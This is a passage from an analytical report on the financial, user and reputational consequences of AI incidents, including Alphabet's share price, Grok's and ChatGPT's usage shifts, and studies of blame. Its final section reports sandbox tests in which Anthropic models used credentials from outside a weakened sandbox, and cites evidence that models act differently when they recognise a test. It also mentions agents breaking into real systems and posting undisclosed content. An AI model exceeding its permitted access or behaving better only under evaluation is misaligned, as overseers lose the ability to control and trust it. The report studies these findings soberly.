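Google's decision a year later to pause Gemini's generation of images of people had a much smaller visible effect on Alphabet's share price. Options Analysis Suite's *GOOG Options History* (2024) gives a range of $137.28 to $150.16 for February. A fall from the highest price to the lowest would be 8.6%, so the images cannot have lowered the price by more than that during the month unless other news was pushing it up. Their effect was probably well below 8.6%, because the range also includes the month's other price movements.

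Option prices give another measure of investors' alarm. An option is a contract to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price, and it costs more when traders expect the share price to move a lot. Analysts use option prices to calculate the size of the movement traders expect, known as implied volatility. Alphabet's implied volatility rose 13.9% on 26 February, the Monday after the pause, its largest jump of the month. Traders then expected the share price to move about 7.3% over the next 30 days, compared with an average expectation of 6.6% during the month.

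Even after the jump, implied volatility was only 29.5% of the way from its lowest point of the past year to its highest, so traders had expected much larger price swings at other times. Implied volatility rises when traders expect good news as well as bad, so the jump alone does not show that they feared for Google's reputation.

Alphabet's shares later fell further, to a 2024 low of $132.08, but ended the year at $190.44, according to Macrotrends' *Alphabet Inc* (2025). That was 27% above February's highest price. The shares gained 35.6% over the year, compared with about 23% for the S&P 500. Any lasting penalty for the images was too small to keep Alphabet from beating the market.

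### Studies of many incidents

The Bard error is famous partly because the share price fell so far, while incidents that investors ignored never became "$100 billion" stories. To find the typical effect, researchers have to collect the incidents before looking at share prices.

Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' value. Failures of accuracy did the most damage, followed in order by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. This fits the evidence that harm to customers costs a company more than harm to outsiders, such as applicants rejected by an unfair hiring tool, but only loosely, because the researchers sorted the failures by type and not by victim.

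The study also found that small companies lost a larger share of their value than large ones, which suggests that giants such as Alphabet and Meta lose relatively little. But recent failures did more damage than earlier ones, so a penalty that was slight in 2018 might be larger now. The sample also includes companies that only use AI in their services, whose customers may react differently from a developer's.

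Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, report a far larger effect. The five American banks and financial companies they studied lost an average of 21.04% of their market value in the short term after AI incidents. That is more than half the 38% loss that Karpoff and colleagues found for companies that published false accounts, and it seems implausibly large for a typical AI incident.

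An average over five companies can depend almost entirely on one of them. If one company lost 80% of its value and the other four lost 6.3% each, the average loss would be 21.04%. The 95% confidence interval, a range of averages compatible with those five results, would run from a loss of 62% to a gain of 20%. The companies with incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flows than companies without them. Durongkadej and colleagues see this as part of the incidents' impact, but companies already in trouble may be more prone to incidents, and their shares may have been falling anyway.

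The same study found that the rest of the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. If that figure is right, investors mostly treated the incidents as the affected companies' own problems and did not mark down other banks that used AI.

Larger samples have their own problems, as research on cyber incidents illustrates. For two decades, studies had mostly agreed that hacks and data breaches reduce a company's market value. Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues tested this in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, using 167 incidents at 73 North American companies. They found the incidents by filtering 106,248 news headlines by keyword and with a language model, then checking the last few hundred by hand.

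Shares fell by an average of 0.89% over the three days around an incident. The t-statistic measures the size of this average relative to its uncertainty, and a value beyond about 2 in either direction is usually considered statistically significant. It was −1.95 with conventional methods, which is borderline, but −0.16 after two corrections, which is far from significant.

One correction deals with the fact that share prices swing more widely on the day of an incident than on an ordinary day. A margin of error based on ordinary days is therefore too narrow. The other allows for the tendency of similar companies' shares to move together, so that 167 incidents contain less information than 167 independent ones would. Even a very weak link has a large effect in a big sample. The margin of error grows by a factor of

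√(1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of observations and r is their average correlation. Maréchal and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.012. With 167 observations, that would still widen the margin by a factor of about 1.7.

The 0.89% figure also subtracts only the share's own average return, not the market's movement on the day. A fuller model that removes the market's movement gives an average loss of 0.74%. Its t-statistic fell from −1.86 to −0.70 after the corrections.

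Cyber incidents may still hurt shareholders. The data are compatible with no loss, but also with a loss of 0.89%, which would have been about $12 billion for Alphabet in early 2023. Data breaches stood out, with an average loss of about 1.3%, close to what Akey and colleagues found. But the researchers compared eleven types of incident. Even if none of the types mattered, there would be a 43% chance that at least one appeared statistically significant by chance, assuming the tests were independent. The average breach cost $1.9 billion and the median only $105 million, so a few large companies account for most of the total.

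Song and colleagues' finding needs similar caution. Their sample is somewhat smaller, and shares of companies that work with AI may well move together more than shares in general. Their evidence makes it likely that AI failures cost companies something, but it doesn't firmly support the exact ranking of the types of failure.

### Whether investors charge for the risk in advance

Event studies measure how share prices change after an incident. If investors thought a company was prone to incidents, they could also demand a higher return for holding its shares before any incident occurred. This would keep its share price lower, and the company would raise less money from each new share it sold.

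In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) looked for such a premium. Shen collected 7,787 articles about AI risk that the *Wall Street Journal* published between 2016 and 2025, used software to find recurring topics, and matched those topics to a standard list of seven kinds of AI risk. Only four received enough distinct coverage to track day by day: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and harm to society and the environment. Shen measured how each company's shares moved when there was more news than expected about each of these risks, then checked whether the more sensitive shares earned higher returns.

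Only misinformation showed a reliable effect. The shares that responded most favourably to news about misinformation earned about 0.5% a month (about 6% a year) more than those that responded least favourably, after adjusting for other known influences on returns.

Shen concludes that the measure probably tracks how clear AI policy is, because coverage of misinformation peaked mainly around government policy, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, American executive orders and companies' voluntary safety commitments. The shares in question do well when the rules become clearer and badly when they are uncertain, and investors want compensation for that risk. The result therefore may not show, as it first appears to, that investors make companies pay for the risk of false answers like Bard's.

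Theory gives a reason to doubt that investors demand a higher return for the risk of ordinary incidents. An investor who owns shares in 500 companies loses very little when one of them has an embarrassing failure, so they don't need extra return for bearing that risk. Only risks that hit many companies at once should earn a premium. A developer's shares may still fall after an incident because investors expect lower profits. But a reputation for carelessness should not add a risk premium to the developer's cost of capital, so investors have one less way to discipline it before an incident occurs.

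The study produced no usable measure for some of the most relevant risks. These include discrimination and toxic content, which would cover Grok's praise of Hitler, and failures of AI systems themselves. Shen had predicted that neither category would carry a premium, because both would mostly concern individual companies.

### News that moves the whole market

An event study needs a benchmark that the incident does not affect, which is hard to find for AI companies. Alphabet was the biggest drag on the S&P 500 on the day of the Bard sell-off, according to Valetkevitch, so Alphabet itself caused part of the index's fall. The resulting error is small when the benchmark is broad. If Alphabet made up 3% of the index, for instance, the other companies fell by 0.9% instead of 1.1%, and Alphabet's abnormal return was −6.7% instead of −6.4%.

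The distortion can be greater with an index of similar companies. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026) give an example in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*. In July 2020, Intel announced long delays to its next generation of chips, and its shares fell while those of AMD, a rival chipmaker, rose. AMD's rise lifted the index of chip companies, which made Intel's predicted return too high and its loss look worse than it was. An incident that drives users from one chatbot to another would have the same effect. If an incident made investors doubt chatbots in general, the index would fall too, and the developer's loss would look too small.

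Johannesson and colleagues suggest several remedies, such as removing the affected rivals from the index or following prices minute by minute. These improve the benchmark but would not have settled what caused the Bard sell-off. The error came out just before the Paris event, so even minute-by-minute prices would have mixed the effects of the two. A single incident also has no comparison group, because researchers cannot observe how Alphabet's shares would have moved that day if the event had still disappointed but Bard had answered the telescope question correctly. In a study of many incidents, unrelated news tends to average out because it helps some companies and hurts others.

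### Developers without a share price

Alphabet is unusual among frontier developers because anyone can look up its value on any trading day. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares when they disclosed the agent incidents of 2026, and neither did xAI when Grok praised Hitler in 2025. Investors value such companies only when the company raises money or existing owners sell shares. An event study of a few days is therefore impossible, and months of other news can separate an incident from the next valuation.

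News about these companies does move other companies' shares. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined share prices around the release of new AI models by five leading developers, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI, which were all unlisted. Shares that are generally most sensitive to AI developments outperformed the least sensitive ones by a wider margin around the releases than at other times. Johannesson and colleagues describe how shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell after Anthropic introduced a tool for legal work in February 2026.

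The cost of an OpenAI incident would be hard to detect in the share price of Microsoft, which had invested around $10 billion in OpenAI by early 2023, because that stake is only part of Microsoft's value. If a stake in an unlisted developer made up 5% of a listed company's value, and an incident cut the developer's worth by a tenth, the listed company's shares would fall by only 0.5%, too little to distinguish from ordinary trading. If the listed company also sold a competing model, it might gain customers from the same incident, and its shares could even rise.

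## What users did: downloads, uninstalls and market share

Users can punish a developer faster than almost anyone else it deals with, because deleting an app takes seconds. Their behaviour is also useful evidence about companies that were not publicly traded when their incidents occurred. Developers publish few usage figures, so most of the evidence comes from research firms such as Apptopia, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, which estimate how many people use each app or website.

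Downloads and uninstalls measure how often people install and remove an app. Daily users are the people who open it on a given day. Market share is an app's percentage of the total for a chosen group of apps, so an app can gain users and still lose share if its rivals grow faster.

### Grok's growth during a scandal

In late December 2025, people began using Grok to undress strangers in photographs. As the outrage spread, Grok became more popular. The app rose from 44th place on Apple's App Store on 26 December to fourth during the uproar, and from 62nd to 13th on Google's store (Molla, *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google's app store rankings*). Daily downloads rose from about 500,000 in late December to nearly 1 million in early January (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini*).

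Two figures for Grok's US market share appeared in February, both from Apptopia. *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (Reuters, 2026) reported 17.8% for January, up from 14% in December. *Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026), one of Apptopia's monthly briefs, reported 15.2%, up from 12%.

The lower figure is Grok's share of daily users across a group of leading chatbot apps. Reuters did not define the higher one, but the shares it gave for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok add up to 100%, so the figure apparently excludes every other app. Blacker's figures for the same three apps are 45.3%, 25.2% and 15.2%. Grok's share of their total is 17.7%, almost exactly the number Reuters gave. On either measure, Grok's share grew by about 27% in a month.

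The company's own user count also rose. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February, said in a filing that 117 million people a month were using Grok's AI features at the end of March, up from 89 million at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026). Reuters reported that an xAI executive boasted at a staff meeting in February that the company had generated 6 billion images in 30 days, six times a figure Google had given for its own tool.

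After the surge, Grok downloads fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to AppMagic estimates that Social Media Today relayed from the *Wall Street Journal*. Downloads count only arrivals, so the drop does not show how many users left. Similarweb's estimate of Grok's daily app users fell much less, from 13.9 million in March to 12.2 million in April (Aaj News, *Elon Musk's Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead*, 2026).

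Still, Grok's downloads fell below their level before the spike. At late December's rate, Grok would have had about 15 million downloads a month, nearly twice the April figure. The two estimates come from different firms, so the gap is approximate.

### Why Grok rose and fell

Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, told Reuters that promotion on X was probably the biggest reason for Grok's growth. X features Grok in its navigation bar and includes premium versions in some paid subscriptions. That may explain much of Grok's rise over the previous year, but steady promotion doesn't explain well why downloads doubled within weeks. New users also increasingly came from outside X. Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X* (2026) found that the share of Grok's users who also used X fell from 63% to 46% over three quarters.

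Demand for the feature behind the scandal fits the timing better. xAI's first restriction may have increased downloads. Molla reported that it limited image generation on X to paying users but left the separate Grok app largely untouched, which gave non-paying users a reason to install the app. Some new users may only have been curious about a chatbot in the news, and download counts cannot distinguish them from people who wanted to make fake nudes.

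Social Media Today suggested that the limits on free use later shrank the audience. If so, xAI lost users for restricting the harmful feature rather than for offering it, which is the opposite of reputational discipline. But the limits cannot explain the whole decline, because American downloads were already falling in February, when Reuters found that the chatbot would still produce such images on request.

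Some decline was likely anyway. Apptopia estimated in its April brief that half of all casual users of AI apps stop using them in any given month. At that rate, one in eight casual users who tried Grok in January would still be using it in April, not counting any who left and came back.

Competition probably contributed more to Grok's decline than disapproval did. By May, 11.1% of Grok's users were also using Claude, nearly three times the January proportion, according to Apptopia. In July Apptopia reported that the people leaving were mainly casual users, whereas disapproval should have driven away some committed users too. Disapproval might also have been expected to drive away women in particular, which would have raised men's share of Grok's audience, but that share, 82% in February, had been falling.

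Interest in the image feature therefore probably drove most of Grok's growth, and the loss of casual users and stronger competition probably caused most of its later decline. Disapproval may have kept some people from trying Grok, but its usage figures do not include people who never installed the app.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

Two months after the Grok scandal began, many ChatGPT users did act on their disapproval, though over a business decision rather than a model failure. The Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes", which could include surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*). OpenAI's chief executive,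 Sam Altman, said the deal kept the same limits on surveillance and weapons that Anthropic had wanted. Users still posted "Cancel ChatGPT" messages and guides to moving to Claude.

The most quoted statistic comes from a Sensor Tower analysis, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). American uninstalls of ChatGPT were 295% higher on Saturday 28 February than on the Friday. This is the increase in uninstalls, not the share of users who deleted the app. If 1,000 of every million users delete the app on a normal day, a 295% increase means that 3,950 did so on the Saturday, or about 0.4% of users. Over the four days to 3 March, uninstalls averaged three times their usual level, which on the same assumption means that ChatGPT lost an extra 0.8% of its users.

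Lee also reported how downloads and daily users in the United States changed from one day to the next:

| | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT daily users | Not given | −13% | −5% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | Not given |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |

Together, the three daily changes left ChatGPT's downloads about 6% below Thursday's level. The 13% fall in daily users may partly reflect lower weekend use, since Lee put daily users only 2% below the previous week. Visits to ChatGPT's website fell by 17%, but Lee measures that fall from 23 February, a Monday, so part of it may be the difference between a weekday and a Sunday.

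Claude's downloads more than doubled in two days. It reached first place on the App Store on the Saturday, and on the Monday it had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. Revenue from in-app subscriptions rose 28% on the Friday and another 25% on the Saturday. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. If 1% of that audience had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%, so Claude could grow substantially while ChatGPT lost only a small share of its users.

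The boycotters had an advantage over critics of Grok because they were already customers and could switch to a close substitute whose maker had just rejected the terms they objected to. The American Bazaar (2026) reported Sensor Tower's broader finding that people are increasingly willing to switch assistants, often because of a specific event.

### Three and six months later

ChatGPT was losing share well before the boycott. Nolan (2026), in *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, reported that it had dropped from 69.1% of American daily app users in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later. Apptopia's briefs give these shares for the following months:

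| Month in 2026 | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 45.3% | 1.5% | 15.2% |
| February | 42% | 4% | 15.3% |
| March | 38.7% | 10% | 13.5% |
| April | 38.1% | 13.1% | Not given |

ChatGPT's share fell by about 3.3 points in March, from 42% to 38.7%, in the first full month after the Pentagon deal. But it had fallen by the same amount in February, when there was no boycott until the last day. Apptopia also found that the whole market grew 5% in March, so ChatGPT lost only about 3% of its daily users. Its downloads rose 8% that month.

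Claude's gains were far larger and lasted longer. It had about 17% of the American app market in May, after three months, and 14.4% in August, after six. By August, however, Apptopia was also counting Meta's chatbot, which lowered the other apps' shares. Apptopia put Claude's August downloads at 57% below their March high and its daily users at 12.4% below their June peak. Claude kept growing on the web, with 11.7% of worldwide visits to chatbot sites in October, up from under 2% a year earlier, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026).

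It is unclear how much of this growth came from the boycott. Claude ranked 42nd on the App Store before its Super Bowl advertisements in February, then rose into the top ten and stayed there. Apptopia attributed Claude's success largely to better products and advertising, "not necessarily consumer support in the face of government scrutiny". Claude's share was already growing fast before the Pentagon deal. It more than doubled in February, and almost all of that month preceded the deal.

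Most of Claude's new users do not seem to have given up ChatGPT. The share of Claude's users who also used ChatGPT rose from 58.3% in January to 65.8% in May. They may still have used ChatGPT less. Apptopia compared how much time people spent in an app in the 30 days before and after they installed a rival, and found that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT. In the three other pairings it tested, people spent more time in the app they already had.

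ChatGPT continued to grow worldwide. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reported that it had passed 1 billion monthly app users by June. OpenAI's own count of weekly users rose from more than 900 million in late February to about 1.2 billion by November. The boycott may have slowed that growth, but any lasting loss was small for a company of OpenAI's size.

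Grok did worse over a similar period. Its daily users in the US fell 28.2% between April and June, far more than the market as a whole. In August, after the release of a new model, Grok 4.6, daily users rose 1.9%, the first monthly increase since February, and downloads rose 16.6%. Nothing about the image scandal had changed, which again suggests users were responding mainly to the product.

### Consumers, contracts and the cost of leaving

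App figures mostly describe consumers. Many companies connect their own software to a model through an application programming interface (API) and pay according to use. Nolan points out that app data miss this business. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78 to 54 in one year* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic earn much of their money from API access and coding tools, which website figures also leave out. A developer could lose a million casual users with little effect on its revenue, while the loss of a few large contracts might not change its App Store ranking at all.

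A company's share of the business market can also be very different from its share of the consumer market. In a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, Anthropic had about a third of the business market in early 2026, ahead of OpenAI at 25%. At the time, Claude had 1.5% of American daily app users.

The difference matters because changing supplier involves more money, time and risk for a company than for a consumer. A consumer who leaves ChatGPT may lose a history of past conversations, though Anthropic had reduced that loss with a feature for importing a chatbot's memories. A company may have to rewrite software, repeat its tests, retrain staff and wait for a contract to end. Kim's study of retired models found that few customers change supplier even when they have to replace their model anyway.

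These costs can delay a reaction as well as weaken it. A company that loses confidence in a developer in March may keep paying until its contract expires in December, and by then it will have other reasons to leave. But a business customer that does leave takes much more money with it than an individual subscriber does. Grok had little to lose among either businesses or consumers. Social Media Today reported that it was far behind its rivals in corporate use, and a survey of 260,000 Americans found that only 0.174% paid for it in the second quarter of 2026, according to Republic World's *Musk's Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead* (2026).

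Many consumers also stay out of habit. Apptopia found that 86% of American users relied on a single chatbot app in the second quarter of 2026, counting only apps they opened at least five times a month. a16z's *State of Consumer AI 2025* (2025) reported that only 9% of consumers paid for more than one of four leading AI products. Someone with two subscriptions can punish a developer by cancelling one, without having to learn a new chatbot as a user of only one would. According to Apptopia's brief on April, the heaviest users almost never stop altogether, so the users whom a scandal drives away most easily may matter least to revenue.

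### Google's failures and the agent incidents

The Bard error of 2023 could not drive users away, because Bard was not yet open to the public. The Gemini images of February 2024 could have, but the effect is hard to measure. *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (2026), an analysis by the OECD's AI team, estimates monthly visitors to the websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but its series starts in February 2024, the same month Google paused the images, so there is no earlier month for comparison. Whatever users Gemini lost, it grew to more than 750 million monthly users by the end of 2025.

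The available figures are too broad to isolate any effect of the 2026 agent incidents. ChatGPT had an estimated 61.35 billion web and app sessions in September, a record, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). That month, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed its agents' posts on outside websites. The record rules out a mass departure, but new users could have masked a smaller loss.

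Claude's figures could easily overstate the effect of the incidents. Its American daily users fell 7.0% in August, just after Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems. But daily users had peaked in June, before the disclosure, and downloads in March. Daily use of the leading chatbot apps also fell 3.9% in August, so a market-wide decline could account for more than half of Claude's. The rest could reflect the incidents, a fading fashion for Claude or the growth of Meta's chatbot.

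### What usage figures can measure

A reaction can look much larger or smaller depending on the measure used. In 2026, ChatGPT had 38.7% of American daily app users in March, about half of worldwide visits to chatbot websites in April, and 81% of sessions across six services in September. These figures differ mainly because they count different things. The estimates also have gaps. Sensor Tower, for example, covers Apple's and Google's app stores but not the others that many people use in China, according to *State of Mobile 2026 report shows AI chatbot search and assistant growth* (2026).

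Changes within a single data series are more reliable than comparisons between series, and they can show when users reacted and roughly how strongly. The surge in ChatGPT uninstalls began the day after Anthropic lost its contract and was too large to be ordinary variation. It is harder to establish how long the effect lasted, because that depends on what would have happened without the boycott. ChatGPT's market share in April was still below its February level, but little or no lower than the decline already under way would have left it.

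Gemini, which had no part in the Pentagon dispute, can serve as a rough control. Its American downloads rose 9% over the same two days in February, compared with a normal daily rise of 2%. Claude's increase was far larger, so the dispute probably contributed to it. But Anthropic was in the news all weekend, and publicity also attracts people who have no opinion about military contracts.

Reviews indicate motive more directly than uninstall counts do. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose 775% on the Saturday, which is strong evidence of anger. But only a small minority of users write reviews, and someone can leave one star and keep the app. A person who deleted ChatGPT that day may have been protesting, or may have read about Claude that morning and preferred it. Uninstall counts include both groups, and the only way to separate them is to ask users why they left.

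## Whom people blame, and what a brand tells them

Experiments can reveal more about motive than uninstall counts, because researchers can give two groups the same story with one detail changed and compare their answers. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) did this in 13 studies of failures in public services, with 3,724 participants. They tested whether people who hear that one AI system has failed expect a different system to fail too. If they do, part of the damage from an incident falls on companies that had nothing to do with it.

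### How blame spreads

In one study, 205 people read a news article about an error in Arkansas that cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the error, and half that a person had. The first group then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm working for Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, and the second group rated another person. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap is 0.36 standard deviations, which falls between what researchers usually call small (0.2) and medium (0.5).

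The gap was almost the same in a representative sample of 300 Americans (0.35) and among 202 people with a background in computing (0.34). In another study, people who did well on a test of AI knowledge generalised as much as people who did badly. Technical knowledge may therefore not stop business customers from judging one developer by another's failure.

Longoni and colleagues argue that people see algorithms as all alike. To test this, they told some participants that different contractors train each state's algorithm, so the algorithms have very little in common. The score for expected chance of failure fell from 5.28 to 4.64, which was no longer significantly above the score for a person. But this nearly gave participants the answer, and a real developer would find it harder to persuade the public that its models are unlike its rivals'.

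Every group in these studies read about a failure. In one study, 200 people read about a failure in one police department's monitoring of child abuse, then rated their trust in a different department. Trust averaged 4.02 if both departments used people and 2.52 if both used algorithms. Some of that difference could reflect a dislike of such algorithms that participants already had.

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, included the missing comparison. In two experiments, with 720 and 684 American participants, an office assistant either installs ordinary software or deliberately installs malicious software as an excuse for falling behind. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant was to do various harmful things, and how likely its whole group was.

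| Who participants rated | After ordinary conduct | After sabotage | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: the chatbot | 2.63 | 4.53 | 1.90 |
| Chatbot assistants in general | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Second experiment: an AI named Ezal | 2.38 | 5.17 | 2.79 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Second experiment: a human named Ezal | 2.70 | 5.58 | 2.88 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

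The rises for the two AI groups are large, roughly 0.9 and 0.8 standard deviations. The damage to AIs as a group was 63% of the damage to the guilty chatbot in the first experiment and 39% in the second. Giving Ezal its own name therefore did not confine the blame to it, although it may have helped. The lower share in the second experiment could also be because it asked about a broader group.

The experiments give mixed evidence on whether blame spreads more readily among AIs than among humans. In the first, blame spread from one human assistant to human assistants in general, as it did with chatbots, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. In the second, where the groups were AIs in general and humans in general, blame spread only for AI. People may generalise about any narrow group they don't belong to.

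Neither team varied the name of a real developer, and both measured opinions minutes after a made-up or unfamiliar story. A closer test would describe the same incident to all participants, attribute it to OpenAI for half and to Google for the other half, and ask about both companies again a month later.

### What a careful developer loses

If blame spreads, careless companies escape part of the cost of their failures. Suppose a failure costs one of five equally large developers $100 million in lost trust, and each of the other four loses 40% as much, close to the share in the second experiment. The industry loses $260 million, but the careless developer bears only 38% of it. A $150 million safeguard that prevented the failure would have cost the developer more than it saved them, even though it would have saved the industry $110 million overall. These figures are only an illustration, since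 sales may not fall in the same proportion as opinions in an experiment.

The careful developers also gain less from their care. In the example, they end up $60 million ahead of the careless one instead of $100 million. Customers who think all AI companies are alike have little reason to switch, which would also reduce the careless developer's loss.

When blame for an incident spreads to other developers, it at least gives careful ones a reason to lobby for rules that bind everyone, or to advertise how they differ. Advertising differences can work, as Claude's gains during the ChatGPT boycott suggest. But failures inside a model are harder to compare, because customers cannot see which rival would have avoided them.

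### Blaming the company instead of the AI

Blame may spread less when people see an incident as a company's failure rather than an algorithm's. Longoni and colleagues gave 299 people a story that attributed wrong benefit payments to an algorithm, a person or a brand. Participants rated the chance of a similar failure at 5.14 for another algorithm and 4.21 for another brand, a gap of 0.71 standard deviations. They mostly assumed that people had made the brand's decisions. The study had no comparison group that read about no failure, so participants may simply have expected fewer errors from companies to begin with. Still, blaming "OpenAI" in a headline may do less harm to Google than blaming "AI".

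People seem willing to blame developers. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants gave the developer average blame scores of 78 and 82 in two versions of a scenario, compared with 49 and 68 for the AI system. They also blamed the human and the AI system slightly less when the developer appeared in the scenario. But blaming a developer in a story about one company is easier than working out which of several real companies deserves more trust.

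How much people blame an AI for an error may also be a poor guide to how dangerous the error is. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) reproduces the abstract of a study in which people assumed that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI, and so concluded too much from its failures on tasks that are easy for humans. A chatbot that miscounts the letters in a word might lose more trust than one that makes a subtle error about a drug dose. A developer protecting its reputation would then have reason to fix the counting error first.

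### What opinion polls measure

Polls could show whether the public ranks developers by their conduct, but many cover the industry as a whole. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked Americans in November about the leaders of "major AI companies", so it doesn't show whether they trust Anthropic's leaders more than xAI's. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reported in August that Americans dislike AI companies and their leaders and think they have too much influence on lawmakers. In Britain, YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most people have a negative opinion of AI firms, though they view them far more favourably than tobacco and gambling firms.

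Repeated polls are more useful because they can show whether opinion changes after an incident. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Opinion of AI improved around the time OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed its agents' posts on outside websites. If each poll had 1,000 respondents, a change of more than about 4.4 points would be unlikely to be due to chance, and only the fall in unfavourable views was that large. The poll covered AI in general, so OpenAI's own reputation could still have fallen.

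Even a poll that names companies can mix together awareness, political sympathy and judgements of safety. Awareness alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose 90% of people know company A and half of them like it, while 30% know company B and two thirds of them like it. A poll of everyone would put A ahead by 45% to 20%, although B is liked by a larger share of the people who know it than A is.

Political sympathy can affect opinions of AI developers because people associate some of them with a party, a person or a public dispute. Navigator Research found that Republicans view AI more favourably than Americans overall. Someone who praised Anthropic during its dispute with the Pentagon might have been thinking of military contracts rather than how Claude behaves. TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) describes a CNBC poll that asked people aged 18 to 34 about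 nine named technology leaders. Such a poll can show opinions of each leader separately, but an answer about Elon Musk may have little to do with Grok's safety filters. Worries about work can also affect the answers. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* reported a survey the same month in which nearly half of young people expected AI to harm their careers.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) addressed safety more directly. Its researchers asked whether people trusted the creators of large language models, with OpenAI as the example, to "put safety over profits". They averaged the answer with two others, on trust in AI companies and on whether an AI's creators can control every version of it. A person who trusts OpenAI's skill but not its motives can therefore get the same score as someone who is unsure about all three questions.

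To isolate a company's reputation for safety, a pollster would have to ask people who know the company how likely its models are to cause harm, before and after an incident, and ask the same about a rival. None of these polls did that. They show that many people dislike the industry, but a careful company gains no advantage if people dislike every company equally.

### Three models under one brand

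Another problem for well-informed customers is that models from the same developer can behave very differently. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate a model from everything outside it, and tested several of its models there. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

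A buyer who took Mythos 5 as typical of Anthropic would have expected more than twelve times as many violations from Mythos 5.2 as it committed. A buyer who judged Mythos 5 by Opus 5.5 would have expected far too few, and granted it access that it was likely to abuse. Averaging the three models' results gives 15%, which is more than four times the true figure for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 and less than half the figure for Mythos 5. The product names don't help either, since Mythos 5.2's results were much closer to Opus 5.5's than to Mythos 5's.

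The buyer would have had no warning from Anthropic's overall rating. At the launch in June, Anthropic described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. A rating that covers many kinds of behaviour can be accurate and still hide a weakness in one of them. Models also do not improve steadily in every respect. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 in its system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

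Some differences come from the software around the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Pogorelec reported that when those safeguards block a request, an older model answers instead, with Opus 4.8 handling cybersecurity and Opus 5 handling biology. A customer who chooses Fable 5.2 can therefore receive an answer from a model with a different record.

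The sandbox figures measure what the models did when Anthropic made misconduct easy, so they do not predict how often it happens in ordinary use. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic found signs of such awareness affecting a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Awareness could explain some of the drop from 39%, but probably not all of it, because Opus 5.5 did about as well in the sandbox as Mythos 5.2 with clearly less awareness.

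Testing three models from one company also cannot show whether brands are useful in general. That would require running the same test on many developers' models. If every model from another developer broke out in 80% of scenarios, knowing that a model came from Anthropic would still be valuable, even though Anthropic's own models vary.

### What a brand can still tell a buyer

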